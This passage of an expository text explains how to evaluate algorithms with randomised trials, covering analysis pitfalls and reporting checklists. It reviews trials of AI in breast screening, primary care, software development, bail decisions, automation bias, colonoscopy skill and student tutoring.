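The main analysis should be by intention to treat, which means keeping everyone in their randomly assigned arm, whether or not they used the algorithm. If evaluators in the Wellwood trial had counted only the cases in which doctors used the computer, they would have compared a selected half of the computer arm with all of the controls. Doctors may have skipped the computer when the department was busy or the patient was very ill. The Kenyan trial's main analysis was labelled intention-to-treat but left out 254 visits, split almost evenly between the arms, in which staff had departed from the protocol.

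The choice of denominator can also undo the benefit of randomisation. Wellwood and colleagues reported needless operations as a share of all operations, although the aids could affect who had an operation at all. Liu and colleagues therefore recalculated the rates using all patients. Suppose each arm has 1,000 patients. The control arm has 100 operations, 20 of them needless, and the algorithm arm has 50, 12 of them needless. The needless share of operations rises from 20% to 24%, but the share of patients who have a needless operation falls from 2.0% to 1.2%.

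The analysis of a cluster trial must also account for the clusters. With a design effect of 1.93, an analysis that treats patients as independent gives a confidence interval that is too narrow and should be 39% wider (√1.93 = 1.39). It may therefore show a significant effect where there is none.

Stopping rules state when the evaluators will look at the results and what would make them end the trial early. Without such rules, repeated looks make false positives more likely. If an algorithm has no effect and evaluators test at the 5% level at five equally spaced points, the chance of at least one significant result is about 14%. One remedy is to require much stronger evidence at the early looks, such as a p-value below 0.001. Even then, a trial that stops early for benefit tends to exaggerate the effect, because it is more likely to stop when chance has made the algorithm look better than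 it is. Adaptive trials change their design during the study by rules fixed in advance.

Evaluators usually accept weaker evidence for stopping a trial because of harm than for stopping it because of benefit. In a trial in Kenya, an independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending it, but the protocol had no rule for stopping early because of benefit.

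### SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI

Two checklists from 2020 set out what a trial's protocol and published report should include. *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents SPIRIT-AI, which adds 15 items to an existing protocol checklist for all clinical trials. The existing checklist already covers the comparison, endpoints, sample size, blinding, any stopping rules, and whether the trial tests superiority or non-inferiority. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) presents CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items for the published report.

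The additions are mostly the same in both. Researchers must state the algorithm's intended use and version, how they select its input data, what skills its users need, what it produces and how that output contributes to decisions. They must also describe any analysis of the algorithm's errors, or explain the lack of one, and state whether others can access the system or its code.

Another item covers poor or missing input data. In the Thai eye clinics, the software rejected 21% of the images. If a trial dropped patients with rejected images from the algorithm arm only, the arms would no longer be comparable, because eye diseases such as cataract can spoil a photograph. The evaluators can check image quality before randomisation and apply the same standard to everyone. But if the software will reject images in ordinary use, they should keep those patients in the trial and include their outcomes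 in the results.

*Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* examined 65 trials published after CONSORT-AI. The median trial met 90% of the CONSORT-AI requirements, though only ten trials reported using the guideline. Many did not state the algorithm's version, so a buyer cannot tell whether the product on sale is the one that was tested. As with TRIPOD+AI, a study can meet every reporting requirement and still be poor, for example because it has too few patients or an unimportant endpoint. CONSORT-AI deliberately left out systems that keep learning during use, because its drafters knew of no tangible examples in health care at the time.

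### When randomising is ethical

Randomising is easiest to justify under equipoise, when informed people are uncertain whether the algorithm is better than existing practice. The usual alternative to a trial is to give the algorithm to everyone, which exposes more people to the same risk and leaves no control group for detecting harm. This is a stronger argument for trials than the one Liu and colleagues make, that ethics should not be a barrier to trials of decision aids because the aids are meant to benefit patients. An algorithm meant to benefit patients can still harm them, as did the model that led doctors to withhold radiotherapy.

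Equipoise does not justify a trial of a system that has not gone through the earlier phases, because a silent trial can find a fault like the one in the Toronto kidney model without putting a child at risk. If good trials have already shown that an algorithm saves lives in similar settings, withholding it from a control group is hard to defend. When an organisation can afford the algorithm for only half of its sites, a lottery is at least as fair as most other ways of choosing them.

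Some organisations prefer a stepped-wedge trial because every site eventually gets the algorithm. Park and colleagues consider this desirable if people already think the algorithm is beneficial. But if it turns out to be harmful, every site will have used it unless the evaluators stop the trial in time.

Consent is harder to arrange in a cluster trial. A patient can refuse to share data but may be unable to avoid software that the clinic runs for everyone. The clinicians are also subjects of the research, since the trial measures their decisions. Agweyu and colleagues obtained written consent from both clinicians and patients. In Zelen's design, researchers randomise patients first and ask only those assigned to the algorithm for consent. The others get standard care, and researchers use their data without asking, often without telling them that they are in a study. The design makes recruitment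 easier, and Van Kessel and colleagues consider it suitable for low-risk interventions.

Outside medicine, people often cannot refuse the decision. A defendant cannot choose another court, and a benefits claimant cannot choose another agency. Evaluators can limit the risk by randomising whether the official sees the algorithm's recommendation. The official still makes every decision, and the person keeps the usual right of appeal. This protects people only if officials feel free to disagree with the recommendation, so the evaluators should record how often they disagree.

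## What randomised trials have found

Randomised trials have shown that algorithms can change what professionals do, such as how many tumours radiologists find or how well clinicians write their notes. They have rarely shown that people are better off as a result, partly because few trials measured this and some of those that did were too small to detect a benefit.

### Breast screening in Sweden

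The MASAI trial tested AI in Sweden's breast screening programme, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram (breast X-ray). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two read it.

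The primary endpoint was the rate of interval cancers, those that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. They are typically more aggressive than other breast cancers. The non-inferiority margin was 20%, so a rate up to 1.2 times that of double reading was acceptable. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

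| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit is below the non-inferiority margin of 1.20, so AI-supported screening was non-inferior. But the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the trial did not show that AI reduces them.

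Many reports nevertheless presented a 12% reduction as a finding. *AI support in breast cancer screening*, a press release from Lund University, which led the trial, announced "12 per cent fewer interval cancers". Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) also credited AI with the reduction, as did Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, although its headline seems to say the opposite. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) correctly reported noninferiority.

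The evidence that AI reduced interval cancers is weak. The two groups had 175 interval cancers between them. If AI made no difference, each was equally likely to occur in either group, and a gap of 11 or more would arise by chance about four times in ten, which agrees with the trial's p-value of 0.41. A superiority trial would need about 590,000 women per group, 11 times as many as MASAI had, for an 80% chance of confirming a fall from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000.

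The non-inferiority result was also close, because two or three more interval cancers in the AI group would have pushed the upper confidence limit past the 1.20 margin. The 27% reduction in aggressive subtypes that the press release highlighted was a difference between 43 cases and 59, and a gap that large would occur by chance more than one time in ten.

The difference in sensitivity, the share of all cancers (including interval cancers) that screening found, is harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.031). The published figures imply that AI-supported screening found about 76 more cancers (338 versus 262) but had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Since randomisation should have given both groups similar numbers of cancers at the start, most of the additional ones would probably not have come to light within two years without AI. Some would have appeared later, and finding them early may help.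 Others might never have caused harm, so treating them would have been unnecessary. Most of the additional cancers were small but invasive, and so more likely to cause harm than cancers confined to the milk ducts, but the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

The best argument for the software is that it reduced radiologists' reading work by 44% without raising the rate of interval cancers beyond the margin. A screening programme short of radiologists could reasonably adopt it on that basis. But the result may not apply everywhere. In a comment for Science Media Centre Spain, the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez points out that the trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and that its radiologists had moderate to high experience.

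### AI Consult and clinical errors

Two large studies in 2025 tested Penda Health's AI Consult, which checks clinicians' notes and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The first measured errors in care, and the second measured patient outcomes.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reported the first study, which covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. On these figures, using the tool in about 18 visits would avoid one diagnostic error, which implies that the diagnostic error rate fell from about 35%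 to 29%.

The physicians judged each visit from its records alone, so a well-documented visit may have looked better than an equally good one with sparse notes. AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill gaps in their notes, and the largest improvement was in taking the patient's history, where errors fell by 32%. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained a diagnostic error was also only modestly better than chance (a kappa of 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This matters less, because random disagreement between blinded raters tends to hide a real difference rather than create a false one. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis.

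The 16% also reflects Penda's campaign to get clinicians to use the tool. In the first month, diagnostic errors were only 6% lower in the AI group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda then coached the clinicians, appointed enthusiastic colleagues as advisers and told clinicians how they ranked in acting on red alerts. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20% in the AI group. It stayed at about 40% in the other group, where the system recorded alerts without showing them. A clinic that installed the tool without this campaign might see a smaller effect.

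Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit. In the AI group, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 38% of patients answered.

### AI Consult and patient outcomes

The cluster-randomised trial by Agweyu and colleagues began four days after the first study ended. It enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinicians. Treatment failed within 14 days in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and in 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it, an odds ratio of 1.08. When the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because failures were rare, these ratios mean about 8% more failures with the tool before adjustment and about 23% fewer after it.

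The most likely reason for the reversal is that the two groups of patients were distributed differently across clinics. The researchers randomised clinicians, and the balance between the groups varied widely. The Pipeline clinic had 585 patients in the control group and 90 in the AI group, while Kawangware had 24 and 329. If treatment failed more often at clinics where most patients were in the AI group, perhaps because those patients were sicker, the raw failure rate would be higher in the AI group even if the tool did no harm.

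A hypothetical example with two clinics gives the same overall percentages as the trial:

| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 20 of 2,000 (1.0%) | 10 of 1,250 (0.8%) |
| Clinic B | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 56 of 1,750 (3.2%) |
| Both clinics | 60 of 3,000 (2.0%) | 66 of 3,000 (2.2%) |

At each clinic, the failure rate is a fifth lower with AI. The overall rate is higher with AI because more of the AI patients attended Clinic B, where failures are more common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. To correct for it, an analyst can apply each group's rates to the same mix of patients. With 3,250 patients at Clinic A and 2,750 at Clinic B, the failure rate would be 2.4% without AI and 1.9% with it.

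The adjusted result is therefore the better guide to the effect of AI Consult, though it depends on a statistical model fitted to fewer than 200 treatment failures. Agweyu and colleagues report that the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. This fits the explanation, but it is weaker support than it seems because their model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. The adjusted interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that the tool reduces treatment failure.

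The tool may still have a useful effect, though probably not a large one. The researchers estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. If the tool does prevent 23% of failures, confirming this would take about 40,000 patients, assuming the design effect of 1.5 that the researchers used in planning.

The trial also could not rule out rare harm. The reviewers did not attribute any serious adverse event to the tool, and the published summary describes it as safe. But by the rule of three, finding no such events among 4,693 patients is compatible with a rate of up to about six per 10,000. At that upper limit, there would be about 250 serious events across the 400,000 visits that Penda handles each year. This bound also assumes that the reviewers judged every cause correctly. Because follow-up lasted only 14 days, the trial provided little evidence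 about long-term conditions such as diabetes.

### Better notes without clearly better outcomes

As in the first study, the tool improved clinicians' records. Agweyu and colleagues had Kenyan family physicians rate 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the completeness of the notes and the treatment plan were about 70% higher with AI Consult. The raters did not know which clinicians had used AI, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

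The trial found less change in particular treatments. It found no significant difference in whether patients with a fever received the right antibiotics, whether patients with newly diagnosed high blood pressure started treatment, or whether malnourished children were referred to a nutritionist. Some of these groups were small, so the trial could have missed real improvements, but the results are also consistent with the tool improving the notes more than the care. Spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient, while the language model cost $0.04.

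Even a real reduction in errors might barely affect treatment failure. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, told the University of Birmingham that many patients in primary care have conditions that get better without much treatment. If treatment failed in 2.0% of patients and clinical errors caused a quarter of these failures, preventing 16% of the errors would lower the failure rate only to 1.92%. A trial would need about 470,000 patients per arm to detect that difference, even before allowing for clustering.

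Two features of the trial may also have made the tool look less effective. Unlike the first study, the trial added no incentives for clinicians to use the tool. In 1,000 visits with red alerts, the expert panel rated 92% of the tool's advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of visits and partly in another 57.3%. The two studies also took place at the same company within days of each other, so some clinicians in the control group had probably used AI Consult for weeks beforehand. If they had learned from it, the difference between the arms would have been smaller.

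### Reviews of trials in health care

Two reviews show how typical these results are. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026) covers 54 randomised trials from across health care, and *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026) covers 31 trials in heart and vascular disease.

| | Ceccarelli and colleagues | Ong and colleagues |
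|---|---|---|
| Trials | 54 | 31 |
| Favourable main result | 40 (74%) | 22 (71%) |
| No significant effect | 9 | 9 |
| Mixed or unfavourable | 5 | 0 |
| Low risk of bias | 16 | 7 |
| Some concerns about bias | 26 | 15 |
| High risk of bias | 12 | 9 |

More than 70% of the trials in each review had a favourable main result, probably in part because many measured outcomes that are easier to improve than patients' health. Researchers may also be less likely to publish trials that find no effect.

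Only three of the 31 cardiovascular trials had a primary endpoint that Ong and colleagues classed as a hard clinical outcome, such as death or a new stroke. Six trials measured how long a procedure or examination took, and AI saved time in all six. About two-thirds of the trials followed patients for less than a year. In the broader review, several trials tested software that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. In one of these, by Repici and colleagues, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. This is a large improvement in detection, but it does not show how many cancers the software prevented.

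All three cardiovascular trials with hard endpoints had better results with AI. In Taiwan, Lin and colleagues tested a system that warned doctors about high-risk electrocardiograms in 15,965 patients. The death rate over 90 days was 17% lower with the system (95% confidence interval 1% to 30%). In China, Zhang and colleagues tested decision support for stroke care in 21,603 patients and found 26% fewer new vascular events within three months. These trials are the best evidence in either review that an algorithm can improve patients' health, though three trials are too few to show how often that happens.

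The largest trial in the cardiovascular review, by Kelshiker and colleagues, covered 1.55 million patients in the UK, 92% of all the patients in the review. Giving clinicians AI-enabled stethoscopes did not significantly change the number of new heart failure diagnoses.

Several trials found that the algorithm worked but people often did not act on its alerts. In Denmark, Blomberg and colleagues tested software that analysed emergency calls and recognised 85% of cardiac arrests. Dispatchers who received its alerts recognised 93.7% of cardiac arrests, compared with 90.5% for dispatchers who did not, a difference that could be due to chance. Ceccarelli and colleagues report that dispatchers often disregarded the alerts. In a much larger American trial, by Wright and colleagues, clinicians accepted only 22.1% of alerts about diagnoses missing from patients' records, and later measures of the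 quality of care did not significantly improve.

Chatbots and similar tools had the most consistent results in the broader review, with favourable findings in 19 of 22 trials. But these 22 trials included nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered at high risk of bias. Many relied on patients' own reports, lost many participants or compared a chatbot with a waiting list. People on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, so they may report less improvement whether or not the chatbot works.

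The totals depend on how reviewers classify results. Ceccarelli and colleagues counted a trial of AI coaching for people at risk of diabetes as neutral, although it had shown that the AI was non-inferior to human coaches, which was its aim. Ong and colleagues counted a Korean trial of AI guidance for placing coronary stents as showing a significant benefit, although it too had shown only non-inferiority. The counts for the three types of AI in the broader review also add up to more than 40 favourable trials. "About three-quarters" fairly describes the published results, but it is not the probability that a new algorithm will help patients. Ong and colleagues rated the certainty of their combined results as low or very low.

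### Software developers with and without AI

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran one of the best-known randomised trials outside medicine, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

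Before the tasks, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Economics experts had predicted a 39% reduction and machine learning experts 38%. Companies often cite user surveys as evidence that a tool saves time, but a survey of these developers would have wrongly shown a saving.

The choice of endpoint mattered too. Because the developers defined each task before randomisation, AI could not change what counted as a task. The developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when AI was allowed, so a trial that measured productivity in lines of code would probably have reported a gain. As in the Kenyan trial, adjustment changed the result. The raw difference in time was 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be somewhat harder, judging by the developers' forecasts. Adjusting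 for this reduced the estimate to 19%.

Becker and colleagues found evidence that several features of the setting contributed to the slowdown. The developers knew their projects very well, the projects were large, and the AI was often unreliable, with developers accepting fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The researchers warned against applying the result to new projects, unfamiliar code or later models.

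METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, ten of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true time savings were probably larger than its estimates, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

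Withholding tasks from a trial can hide much of a tool's benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it cuts the total from 20 hours to 16, a saving of 20%. The trial will show a saving of 12.5% if the developer withholds two of the four tasks that AI speeds up, and no saving if they withhold all four.

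The first trial may have had a milder form of this problem. One of its participants wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that they had avoided submitting tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. This could have exaggerated the slowdown, though it is unclear by how much.

Developers in the second trial also often worked on something else while an AI agent (a program that carries out a task in many steps on its own) was busy, so it was hard to measure how long each task took. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concluded that newer models do speed up developers materially, but that this trial method had become unreliable. The conclusion about speed is based on the measured times, interviews and the likely direction of the bias, so the size of the speedup remains very uncertain.

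METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, which might persuade more developers to accept working without AI. It could also give everyone a fixed set of tasks so that developers couldn't withhold any, but those tasks would be less like real work. Randomising developers rather than individual tasks would prevent them from choosing tasks according to whether AI is allowed, but even more of them might refuse to take part. Evaluators of other tools would do better to run the trial before users come to depend on the tool, because after that the people who benefit most may be the hardest to recruit.

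### A risk score for judges

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers tested whether a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) helps judges decide on bail. The PSA uses a defendant's age and nine factors from their criminal history to estimate the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime before trial. A separate formula turns these estimates into a recommendation. The judge can release the defendant on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or set cash bail, which the defendant must pay to be released.

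Imai and colleagues described the experiment in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). Court staff numbered the cases in the order they arrived and calculated a score for each. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) explains that judges saw the score only in even-numbered cases, over 30 months between 2017 and 2019. This method should work almost as well as strict randomisation if nobody can influence a case's number.

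*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. Judges' decisions matched the PSA recommendation in 69.9% of cases when they did not see it and 75.5% when they did. The recommendation therefore influenced some individual decisions, but judges set cash bail in about 25% of cases either way.

It is difficult to tell whether the decisions improved. If a judge releases someone who then misses court, the mistake is visible. But if a judge sets bail for someone who would have come to court anyway, nobody can observe what would have happened on a signature bond. Randomisation makes it possible to compare the error rates without knowing this. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants:

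| | Judge does not see the score | Judge sees the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, missed court | 150 | 140 |
| Signature bond, came to court | 600 | 610 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 250 |

N is the number of defendants who would come to court on a signature bond. Without the score, 600 of them get a signature bond, so N − 600 get cash bail unnecessarily. With the score, N − 610 do. N is unknown, but randomisation makes it about the same in both groups, so it cancels out of the comparison. In this example, seeing the score prevents ten mistaken releases and ten unnecessary bail decisions, or 20 errors per 1,000 defendants. The method assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision.

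In the trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing judges the score did not significantly change their error rate. For missed court dates and new violent crime, they estimated that following the recommendations alone would have produced more errors than the judges made, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who did not need it. The PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while judges set it in 25%.

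These error rates give equal weight to an unnecessary bail decision and a mistaken release. A court that considered a violent crime much worse than unnecessary bail might rank the judges and the score differently. Judges saw the score in half of their cases, so they could have learned which factors raised it and applied them to the other half. This contamination may have hidden some of the score's effect.

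The score could also have a different effect in courts with different procedures. *Triage Score* (2026) describes another randomised trial of the PSA, in four Utah counties, where judges make the first release decision from written files, without a live hearing. These judges have less other information about the defendant and may rely on the score more.

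## Testing for side effects on users and organisations

In a field trial, researchers usually judge an algorithm by its intended effect, such as finding more tumours. A side effect is any other effect of using the system, including effects on users' skills and habits. Some side effects are welcome. For example, the computer aid for abdominal pain may have helped mainly by making junior doctors commit to a diagnosis. Harmful side effects can cancel out the benefit, and researchers will find them only if they look for them. The table lists the main kinds of side effect, apart from the emotional effects of chatbots.

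| Side effect | Example | Study that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong advice | A radiologist clears a scan because the software did | Experiment with deliberately wrong advice |
| Loss of skill | A doctor misses more when the software is off | Withdrawal test, with a group that never had the software |
| Alert fatigue | Nurses stop reading alerts after some months | Trial long enough to track responses month by month |
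| Extra tests and treatment | False alarms lead to biopsies | Randomised trial that counts procedures in both arms |
| Harm concentrated in one group | Patients who speak another language do worse | Randomised trial with enough people from that group |

### Acceptance of wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a wrong answer because a machine produced it. It is hard to measure with ordinary cases because a good system is rarely wrong. If an algorithm is right 95% of the time, a test with 40 cases will contain only about two errors, so researchers deliberately add more.

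A randomised trial first published in 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) if they wished. One group got suggestions without errors, while the other got suggestions in which the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, and those exposed to the errors did significantly worse, despite their training.

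Because about 30% of the doctors never looked at the suggestions, the difference between the groups understates the effect on those who did. A gap of 10 percentage points overall, for example, would mean about 14 points among the doctors who looked (10 / 0.7). The trial was small and used written cases. It also had no group without AI, so it could not test whether wrong advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong advice made them less accurate than they were unaided.

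Experience seems to give partial protection against wrong suggestions. In an experiment that Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 46% for the most experienced.

An algorithm can improve its users' average results and still leave them vulnerable to its errors. Suppose users are right in 80% of cases without advice, 95% with correct advice and 40% with wrong advice. If the algorithm is right 90% of the time, its users are right in 89.5% of cases (0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 40). If its accuracy later drops to 70%, they are right in only 78.5%, which is worse than without it. The break-even point is an accuracy of about 73%. A field trial run while accuracy was 90% would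 show the 9.5-point gain but not this risk. Testers can measure the 40% figure by deliberately giving users some wrong advice. The calculation assumes that all cases are equally hard.

Making users more sceptical is not enough, because they may then reject good advice too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, which describes a randomised trial with 72 doctors, defines the goal as matching scrutiny to the accuracy of the recommendation. Showing users the algorithm's reasons does not reliably achieve this, because explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

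Organisations and courts can add to the pressure to agree with an algorithm. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who do so are at greater risk of losing a malpractice suit. A doctor who knows this may follow the AI's advice against their own judgement. Laboratory tests will miss this effect because the participants face no risk of being sued.

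### Loss of skill in colonoscopy

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. After that, the software ran only on some days. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

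Before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The fall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points) remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to such software become less motivated and less focused without it.

But the centres' workload also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to examine more people from their waiting lists. The total number of procedures, with and without the software, rose from 795 to 1,382. The additional patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, or the endoscopists may have hurried. The researchers had no data on how long the endoscopists spent looking, and the reason for the examination was unknown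 for 37% of patients.

Another reason for caution is that endoscopists using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%, although that difference could be due to chance. If they had only become worse at working alone, the software should have kept detection at its old level or raised it. Perhaps the patients had changed, or the endoscopists also looked less carefully when the software was on.

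Budzyń and colleagues conclude from the same figures that a trial comparing only colonoscopies done with and without the software after it arrived would have shown a gain, from 22.4% to 25.3%, even though both rates were lower than before. If using an algorithm makes people worse at working without it, a trial in which the same people work in both arms will exaggerate the benefit. Evaluators can avoid this by including a group of users who never get the algorithm.

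A Norwegian study removed the software altogether. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before | With software | After removal |
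|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the software than before getting it. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish endoscopists were still using the software on other days, so any loss of skill may fade once people stop using it.

The Norwegian result is also weaker than it looks. For the experienced endoscopists, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio was 0.76 to 1.12. The lower limit corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the fall in Poland. The software had not helped this group, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced endoscopists had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Some of them also did few colonoscopies in that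 phase.

Other observational studies suggest that endoscopists learn from the software, but these studies have similar weaknesses. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that endoscopists who had trained with the software later did better, but they studied only six people. Pedersen and colleagues describe a study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without the software did not decline over three years, though ordinary practice in that time could have offset a loss. None of these studies had a randomised control group without the software, so they cannot settle whether the software erodes skill.

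### A GPT-4 tutor for school students

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) describes a randomised trial with such a control group. The trial took place at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023 and involved nearly 1,000 students in about 50 mathematics classes. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam on similar problems without any help.

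During practice, a third of the design's three arms used only notes and textbooks. The second used GPT Base, a chatbot similar to ChatGPT. The third used GPT Tutor, which had the correct solutions and teachers' advice on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints instead of answers. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the estimates from which these scores follow:

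| | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbooks | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%, or 5.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 1 to 10). GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores and made almost no difference to exam scores, with an interval from about 3 points worse to 2 points better. Both chatbots would have ranked above the textbook if the trial had measured only practice scores.

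When the researchers tested GPT Base on the practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. But its errors of logic, the most common kind, did not clearly predict worse exam results on the matching problems. Bastani and colleagues therefore think students did worse mainly because they asked for answers instead of working them out. Students with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, so a survey would have missed the harm.

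The exam came straight after practice, so the trial measured how well students learned something new, not whether they lost a skill they already had. Dolan (2026) notes in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* that the trial covered one subject at one school. Other randomised trials have had different results. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes one in which 334 university students in Berlin studied economics texts with or without a GPT-4 tutor based on those texts. Students with unrestricted access to the tutor scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on an exam without AI. In the Turkish trial, GPT Base lowered scores by 0.19 standard deviations. The effect seems to depend on the task and on how people use the tool.

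The same question arises for adults learning at work. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers with access to AI learned less about an unfamiliar code library.

### Withdrawal tests

Researchers often follow patients after they stop taking a drug, because some effects appear only then. People who stop taking some sleeping pills, for example, can sleep worse for a few nights than they did before treatment. Similarly, an algorithm's effect on its users' skill can go unnoticed for as long as it is running. Users need that skill when the system fails, when a case falls outside its scope and when they have to judge whether its advice is wrong. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* notes that the US aviation regulator has advised pilots to limit their use of autopilot for this reason.

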